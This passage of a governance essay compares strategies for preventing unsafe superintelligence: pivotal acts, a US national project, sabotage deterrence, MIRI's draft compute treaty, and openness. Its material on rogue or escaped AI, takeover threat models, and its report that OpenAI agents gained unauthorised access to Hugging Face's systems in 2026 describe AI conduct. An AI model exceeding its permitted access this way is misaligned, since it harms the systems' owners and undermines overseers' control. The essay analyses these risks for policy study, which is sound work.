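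They estimated that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote. Combining the companies' chips without extra spending would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and gain about a year.

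Two years is also the lead that Yudkowsky calls adequate, but Berg and Ho measured their two years against the American trend, not against China. If China accelerated its own project in response, as Harris and Harris expect, the American lead would grow by less than two years, and a theft could eliminate it. Berg and Ho also warn that training runs on this scale need preparatory experiments, which take time regardless of funding, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

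Such a project would be very hard to hide. Berg and Ho calculate that the chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the United States could supply that much power to one site, but everyone whom Harris and Harris asked agreed that China would notice.

### What takes the place of the pivotal act

Aschenbrenner gives the winner the job of stopping others, though he does not describe a single pivotal act. The United States would first use superintelligence to rebuild its armed forces and protect its infrastructure. It would then create a nonproliferation regime, enforce it if necessary, and shut down any rogue superintelligence that escaped from somebody else's careless project. Countries that agreed not to build their own superintelligence would share in the peaceful benefits, and the United States would promise not to use its system to attack them.

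Harris and Harris want the project to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the international situation. They redacted the details. Until researchers can control a general superintelligence, the project would prioritise the narrowest tools that would give the United States a lasting advantage. This is close to MIRI's idea of a minimal aligned AGI. However, Harris and Harris would start a long campaign to delay China at once, before anyone has AGI, using the intelligence agencies and adding AI tools as these became available.

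Whether the argument needs a pivotal act depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. If the danger is conquest, the United States mainly has to avoid coming second. It might be able to live with a Chinese superintelligence that arrived a year later, as it lives with Chinese nuclear weapons, provided its own system could still defend it. But if the danger is an uncontrolled superintelligence, and the offence link holds, the winner would have to stop the Chinese project and every later one, or make sure they were safe.

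Aschenbrenner worries about both uncontrolled AI and conquest, so he does need the step. His argument about uncontrolled AI then depends on much the same premises as MIRI's. His argument about conquest does not, but it commits him to counting a perfectly aligned superintelligence under Chinese control as a defeat, even if it ended the danger from all later projects.

The two arguments also differ on who would control AGI afterwards. Yudkowsky expects one group to keep a veto over every use of it. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the emergency is over, just as Boeing moved from bombers to airliners. He says the government would keep the military uses and enforce safety standards. If supervision had to be as strict as Yudkowsky believes, private companies would have much less room than Aschenbrenner hopes.

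### Would a rival let the project finish?

This assumes that China would let the United States get that far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that it would not. China would feel threatened whether the American project succeeded or failed, because the system could kill everyone if the Americans lost control of it and would put China at their mercy if they didn't. China would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

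Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could begin by spying on a rival's project, then covertly corrupt a training run or bribe an insider. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the cooling systems or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long, could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would leave the project open to sabotage during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to accept this vulnerability, agree on which projects are threatening, and use inspections to protect ordinary AI services from attack.

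Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that governments could stop one another without the nuclear wars Yudkowsky thought it would take. If they are right, states would be using spies, hackers and missiles to do this before anyone had an aligned AGI, and the first-system link would be false, at least for a while.

Harris and Harris accept that a national project would provoke sabotage, but reply that private companies would provoke it too. They think China's most likely plan is to wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, steal the weights, wreck the company's equipment and finish the work itself. They want better defences, offensive counterintelligence, and enough security for the United States to identify an attacker and threaten to retaliate. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks leaving the work to companies would avoid the conflict. It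 does not show that the national project would survive, or address the view that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation, and that it would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it for good. Better computer security could make things worse, because states that could no longer hack a rival's project would have only missile strikes left to threaten. David Abecassis of MIRI has listed changes that the scheme would need before it met the conditions for deterrence.

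The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close the rival is. It could bomb a harmless data centre or wait too long. Inspections would help, but they require some of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope states will use it to develop better ways of checking on one another.

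### Is the race worth winning?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want to survive. They argue that these assumptions, which are supposed to justify a race to build superintelligence, make that race extremely dangerous.

The United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race. The American project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be close, and the United States would not have the lead it was counting on for safety work. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an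 AI race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is only weak evidence about what China would do, because players risk far less than governments do.

Even if the project avoided war, it might lose control of its system. An advantage over every other military would probably require AI to improve very suddenly, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Sudden progress also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. And if the project kept control, the few people in charge would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over China, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

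Katzke and Futerman do not think states are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. These are their illustrative payoffs for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, so a state would need only about 11 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back, which verification could provide even if it were far from perfect.

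The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. Supporters of a national project think that winning would be very valuable and that the United States would probably keep control of its system. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to put the value of winning low. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how likely the winner is to survive, and in what political condition.

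They concede that a frightened state might race even if it knew the danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing then looks safer. But if a treaty with inspections cut the 20 per cent to 5, holding back would look safer, even if the United States still put its own chance of losing control at 10 per cent.

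Harris and Harris reply that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They point to Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's reluctance even to discuss its nuclear build-up. They think an agreement would need chips that report how they are used and that other countries can shut down remotely, and that such chips are years away. Katzke and Futerman think satellites could already spot the enormous data centres, and that inspectors and whistleblowers could provide much of the remaining evidence. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Yudkowsky expects computing requirements to keep falling, so he would regard any such treaty as temporary unless it also restrained research.

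The critics of a race don't agree on the alternative either. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They believe a treaty needs a threat of force behind it. Katzke and Futerman expect the danger of war to keep states from cheating, even without a formal promise to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so that war could also deprive an American project of the hardware it needed to win.

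## The view that governments or coalitions should do the preventing

A government can shut down an AI project without an aligned AGI, by using inspectors, export controls or, in the worst case, missiles. Several people who share much of Yudkowsky's fear therefore reject the first-system link. They agree that somebody has to stop careless builders, but they want governments or a broad coalition to start doing so before AGI exists. MIRI itself has moved to a version of this view.

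### Critch's objection to the pivotal act

By April 2022, Andrew Critch had heard the case for a pivotal act from dozens of people, and at least a dozen people he had met were serious about it. In *Pivotal act intentions*, he summarized the argument in three steps.

1. AGI could cause human extinction if its builders do not align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
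3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the other projects.

Critch accepts the first two steps, though he would change the second to say that *the world* allows the other projects to continue. He denies that the third step follows. A group with an AGI does not have to use it to shut down its rivals, and does not have to act alone. Well before AGI, its researchers will probably build systems with abilities that influential outsiders had thought impossible or harmless. They can demonstrate these systems to the outsiders, who can then help regulate the field.

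Critch is right that the third step needs a further premise, the first-system link. But in his second step an unsafe AGI arrives "eventually", with no deadline, whereas the window link leaves only months or a few years. A law that took ten years to pass could therefore come soon enough in Critch's version of the argument but far too late in Yudkowsky's.

Critch thinks humanity should be able to disable computer hardware in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses that don't require a nuclear explosion. The emergency might be an AGI that had escaped onto the internet, or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. He calls this proposal Idea A, for "alright". Idea B, for "bad", is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such tools.

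One of Critch's reasons is that an AGI sent to destroy other people's property might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its builders don't understand. His other reasons apply even if nobody carries out the plan. A company that intends to shut down its competitors gives them a reason to race, because the winner will keep some control over the future and can apply its own theory of alignment. Employees also change jobs and talk, so people at other companies would start to fear being hurt by an attack on their hardware that went wrong, and Critch expects this fear to make them take more risks.

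The plan also needs unusual employees. In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines a chief executive who has hired people willing to attack other companies for the greater good. That executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against the company itself.

This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on a long lead and no leaks. In the earlier example, the builders had 24 months and needed 18. If their intentions frightened a competitor into finishing seven months sooner, the builders would be one month short. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, since AI companies already race for money and prestige. The plan's drawbacks also don't show that persuading governments would be easier.

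### A process with many participants

Critch still wants humanity to move to a much safer position, but through many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it.

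He thinks a process would be safer because it changes the world one piece at a time, and more practical because it would alarm fewer people and would not need a laboratory staffed by people who think like "villains". He did not predict that humanity would coordinate well enough to do this, and he said his example needed much more detail.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch had left out the frightening details. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused. He had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. Another commenter suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a small explosion, and asked whether a system in the United States would fire on a suspected rogue AI in China.

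Sharing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, as Yudkowsky says, but it can reduce the number of people who face it. If most governments install the emitters voluntarily, the coalition has to force only those that refuse, whereas a laboratory acting alone forces everyone. Neither arrangement solves the technical problem of recognising a rogue AI, and a false alarm in a network of missiles could start a war.

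### Many ordinary jobs in place of one act

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also rejects the pivotal act, although he shares many of Yudkowsky's fears. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, he agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in a sudden coup. He also agrees that preventing people from building them would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were obvious. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, but the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

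Still, he calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He thinks aligned systems can reduce the danger through contributions that need not be decisive on their own. They can advance alignment research, give convincing demonstrations of what unaligned AI might do, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. That free energy could include badly protected computers and profitable opportunities that nobody has taken yet.

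In a world like this, aligned AIs would fill many ordinary roles. Some might run factories, write software and manage armies about as well as unaligned systems could, which would let their users compete successfully with a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. Others might help laboratories negotiate safety agreements or help governments enforce the law.

All of this takes time, and Christiano expects there to be some because he thinks AI will improve gradually. He expects that before any system can design molecular machines, somewhat weaker systems will have done less impressive things and sped up research on both alignment and capabilities. He also thinks checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, so people could use alignment research done by AI. Yudkowsky expects sharper jumps. If a system went from harmless to unstoppable in one step, there would be no slightly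 weaker systems to alarm regulators or use up the free energy.

Christiano's political objection doesn't depend on gradual progress. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. He concedes that persuading governments to impose such restrictions would be an unusual success by historical standards. But he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival, and says that someone would need "extreme confidence" about the details of politics to prefer the laboratory's route. Yudkowsky's estimate of survival already allows for a political solution, so they disagree about governments as well as AI.

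### Whether institutions would act in time

A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* argued that the people Critch criticised were much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, and had not committed a fallacy. According to the commenter, they pictured a world like the present one, where most organisations are not worried about AGI and saying that the United Nations should deal with the problem does no good. The commenter added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

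Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and somebody who ruled the world would need no special technology. Real plans fall in between, and people with less of one ability need more of the other. On this account, Yudkowsky and Critch disagree about which ability is scarcer.

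Pessimists about government action can point to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Governments have received many proposals to ban this work and seen many frightening demonstrations, but there is still no worldwide ban. AI looks harder to restrict because it involves far more money and because people are less familiar with AI catastrophes than with plagues. But a government might feel more threatened by a machine that could overthrow it than by a laboratory virus.

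Nate Soares of MIRI drew a moral conclusion from this pessimism in October 2022. Ideally, he said, a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he argued, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is able to do it. He agreed that a small group should not decide the future. In his view, the group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He compared locking in today's values to letting the ancient Romans lock in theirs.

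Soares assumes that institutions will fail, so his argument isn't evidence that they will. It concerns what a laboratory should do if governments have not acted, and a laboratory could accept it and still spend every year until then trying to make them act. The difficulty is deciding when governments have had enough time to act. The laboratory's own leaders would presumably make that judgement, possibly in a hurry and with a competitor close behind.

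### MIRI's change of plan

At the end of 2024, MIRI explained that it had turned to governments because alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It had started to scale back its alignment programme in late 2020 and 2021, and had moved towards communications and governance in 2023. It now believed that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments joined in suspending frontier AI research.

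MIRI could make this change without thinking better of governments. Its 2017 outline had looked for the most likely route to a good outcome, and that route can change simply because another one gets worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a closed project once had a 6 per cent chance of saving the world and a treaty had 2 per cent. If slow progress on alignment reduces the first figure to 1 per cent, the treaty becomes the better hope even though its chances haven't improved.

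Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, humanity will die out. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That November, MIRI's technical governance team developed the idea further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a halt that could last for decades.

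### How the draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition and bring in as many other countries as possible. They would limit the total number of arithmetic operations each training run can use.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
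| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

A separate limit applies to further training of a model that already exists. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it at 10²³ operations.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by then developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵. People could keep using existing AI systems, but companies could not train new ones on a similar scale. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

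They would enforce the limits mainly through chips, which are harder to hide than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move it to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have that many. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden clusters using sales records, electricity data and reports from whistleblowers. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, at least until engineers had developed reliable monitoring devices to put inside them.

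Limits on chips would make a prohibited training run slow, but they would not stop someone from secretly doing a smaller run that required approval. The draft on the book's website rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster of sixteen would take about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations, or four years at half speed. The same cluster could reach 10²² operations, the level that requires approval, in one or two weeks. Inspectors would therefore also need informants and other evidence.

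#### Why the treaty restricts research

Better algorithms would gradually make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a run of 10²⁴ operations with about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level where monitoring starts. A fifth of one H100 chip, about the power of an ordinary home computer, could then do the work of a 16-chip cluster. A single invention can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

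The treaty would restrict research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many sites. It would allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they are not excited about it.

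#### Enforcement and inspections

Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If they kept trying to build superintelligence, members could launch limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities, as a last resort or in an emergency. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the proposal, compares the coalition to past alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat.

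So the treaty, like the pivotal act, ultimately relies on force. But states would use weapons they already have, under published rules, before anyone had built a system capable of killing everyone. The draft is also meant to avoid the nuclear wars that Yudkowsky thought enforcement would require, by having the states most able to build such a system join first.

The governments might not trust each other. In MIRI's description, the United States and China form the first Executive Council, which acts by unanimous consent and approves short-notice inspections. Either government could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities, although both would keep spying on each other. In the version on the book's website, a council of 15 countries approves inspections by majority vote. This removes the veto, but a superpower might be less willing to sign such a treaty. A country could also leave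 the bilateral treaty with 12 months' notice, during which the others would try to ensure it could not build superintelligence afterwards.

Scher and colleagues believed their proposed treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing. They also said the political will did not exist, and that new methods of building AI could make the treaty less effective.

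### Which links MIRI kept

MIRI kept the part of the argument about offence. Scher and colleagues write that anyone who builds superintelligence, anywhere, threatens everyone, and they do not expect better defences to be enough. The annotations to the book's treaty compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb anyway, and with superintelligence even one such failure would be too many.

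This view also keeps the argument's step about a window of time, with new estimates of its length. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures measure the time to reach the current frontier, and Scher and colleagues don't know how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence.

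MIRI dropped the first-system link, since states, rather than an aligned AGI, would now stop the other builders. No builder would need a protected lead either, so the organisation link no longer applies in its original form. Some of the secrecy remains, because members of the coalition could not share prohibited research, and the results of the coalition's tests on new models would be secret by default. As a precedent, MIRI cites the American doctrine that certain nuclear information is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment somebody thinks of it.

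A halt also removes the need for a single project, though that need might return later. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research and a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with caution. After a few decades, the world might end up with something like the one great project that Yudkowsky called unrealistic, but under international supervision and without a race.

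### What governments did in 2026

Critch had predicted that surprising capabilities would persuade outsiders to support regulation, and events in 2026 tested this. In June, President Trump issued an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated the order as a major change of direction. The order gave officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

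Then in July OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within weeks, the House had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced security standards for AI agents (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Two senators, one from each party, proposed making developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack someone (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

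Outsiders did respond, and Critch deserves some credit for expecting it. But he had imagined companies deliberately showing their systems to influential people, whereas the main demonstration in 2026 was an accident. Outsiders were also responding to an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which largely motivated a bipartisan effort in the Senate, according to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September.

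Binding rules were much harder to get. In mid-September Congress was still far from agreement and Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). By the end of the month the Senate effort had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). At the hearing on rogue AI, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand the lead to China (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Fear of losing that lead makes some people reluctant to restrain the companies and leads others to want a national AGI project.

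The White House chose an agreement with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The agreement is nonbinding, and its first deadlines came only in December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, added that the companies had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

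Auditors who find problems can't close a project. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, has supporters in both parties and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Under the act, officials could limit how fast capabilities grow or require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

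If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Yudkowsky's window is between three months and two years, so that delay could use up most or all of it. The law also could not directly control a Chinese laboratory. The political response in 2026 is good evidence against the view that nothing will persuade politicians to act, but it does not show that they can stop every dangerous project in time.

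That would require other countries to take part, and there has been some progress on this too. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

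MIRI had sketched a gradual path to its treaty a few months earlier. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips and research. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other about large training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after these steps. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have not agreed to the limits that the treaty depends on.

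A commenter on Critch's post observed in 2022 that a shock can change politicians' priorities, though it will not make them wiser. He gave the example of COVID, when regulators could have approved vaccines much faster if somebody had already built the factories and designed the emergency trials. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty partly so that governments would have a text to negotiate from if another incident frightened them enough to want one.

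## The view that many developers and stronger defences are safer

MIRI's treaty and Yudkowsky's closed project both rest on the offence link, the premise that aligned AGIs could not protect everyone from an unaligned one. Several writers reject this premise. They think people could live with some dangerous systems, as they live with criminals and computer viruses, if the defenders were strong enough. Some think a closed project would be the greater danger.

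### The dispute over openness at OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

Musk and Altman announced OpenAI that December. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether having many AIs would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would do the same. He added that if there were only one enormously powerful AI and it went wrong, nothing could counteract it.

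Altman was denying the offence link. His answer assumes that the good AIs would be roughly as capable as the bad one, and that their owners could control them. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked both assumptions in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Instead of Dr. Evil, he imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and make the race unfair. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

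Many AIs can check one another only if they reach similar abilities at about the same time. Alexander worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. He accepted that openness made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis almost eleven years after his post, and people watched AI improve during those years. That counts against a sudden jump to the present level of ability, though one could still come later.

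Alexander also thought that OpenAI's founders worried too much about monopoly. He argued that a government would probably act against any company that became a quarter as powerful as itself. An AI could overpower the government only by improving too quickly for officials to respond, and in that case giving everyone the designs would be dangerous too. He added that he would much rather see Google take over the world than humanity destroyed. Yudkowsky could use the argument about speed, but he would reject the comparison between a Google takeover and extinction as too simple, since he thinks the wrong people in command could produce a future worse than extinction.

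The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, and he wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects. On this view, Dr. Amoral can't do much with a download unless he also owns a data centre. But several careless organisations might own one, and the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

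On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Alexander's post to Musk and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. The same day Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk about the post that if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

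OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange after Musk sued, to show that he had known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. A fuller version of the email chain, taken from the court record, appeared in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Sutskever did not repeat Altman's claim that many AIs would restrain a bad one. He retained the promise to share the benefits but dropped the one to share the science, which is compatible with the organisation link.

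### How openness shortens a lead

The dispute also divided people who worked on AI safety. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to work out the consequences of openness in detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical.

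If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. The leader's advantage shrinks, and more groups can work close to the frontier. If a control method takes six months to add once the rest of the AI works, a leader who is only three months ahead can't add it before others catch up.

Safety measures may also reduce an AI's performance. In one of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader with ten times its rival's computing power would then have a safe system ten times slower than the rival's unsafe version of the same design. A leader that also had better algorithms might overcome this handicap, but openness takes away the algorithmic advantage.

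Bostrom gives a simple model of how openness changes who can win. Building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that *n* researchers who share their work find all of the ideas within *y* years is

(1 − e^(−rny))^k.

The table shows the results over five years if a researcher finds a given idea about once a century, so that *r* is 0.01. These numbers are only for illustration.

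| | One idea needed | Three ideas needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lone researcher | 4.9% | 0.01% |
| Group of 100 | 99.3% | 98% |

If other people publish two of the three ideas, the lone researcher's chances rise about 400-fold, while the large group gains almost nothing. Openness therefore creates many more possible builders, which makes the window link more plausible. Supporters of openness can also use the model to object to secrecy, because the biggest laboratory nearly always wins under complete secrecy.

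Bostrom doubted that a large number of AIs would keep people safe. Openness would encourage developers to copy the same code, and their AIs might then all have the same flaw. AIs could also interact in ways nobody had planned, as far simpler trading programs did in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. And AIs could hold one another in check without protecting humans, just as competition between modern humans did little to protect other hominid species.

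His case for the offence link does not require an AI attacker. As technology develops, destruction may at some stage become much cheaper than protection. For example, it might cost little to engineer a destructive microbe and far too much to guard against it. Somebody would eventually release the microbe by accident, in a war or as blackmail, and this would be harder to avoid if more independent groups had the technology.

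Bostrom argues that openness has advantages. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get clearer feedback when a system can't do something. Outside critics may therefore help safety work more than capabilities work. Rivals who expect to share the benefits of AI also have less reason to rush. He recommends openness about safety methods, goals and governance, all of which a project could publish while keeping its code secret.

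He also considered starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had suggested. Early openness does little harm if the ideas would have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous. But if a project can close at any time, its openness can't reassure anyone that it will share advanced AI, and that reassurance was one of the main reasons for being open.

Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. They depend partly on the great weight he gave to humanity's long-run survival. People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to want AI quickly, because almost one per cent of the population dies each year and superintelligence might save many of them. If his analysis is right, it supports most of the organisation link, since it favours a leader with a long lead and closely guarded algorithms, but it does not show that there should be only one project.

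### Making defence easier

Yudkowsky treats attackers' advantage as a fact that builders have to plan around, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people can change it. In a 2023 essay quoted by Unchained, he complained about plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. His alternative, d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing more power to a central authority.

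*d/acc* (2025) begins with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of waste water and social media has already stopped two outbreaks. This time, air filters reduce transmission before anyone knows about the virus, and a software update then lets pocket air testers detect it. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Each infected person now infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies away without central control or full compliance.

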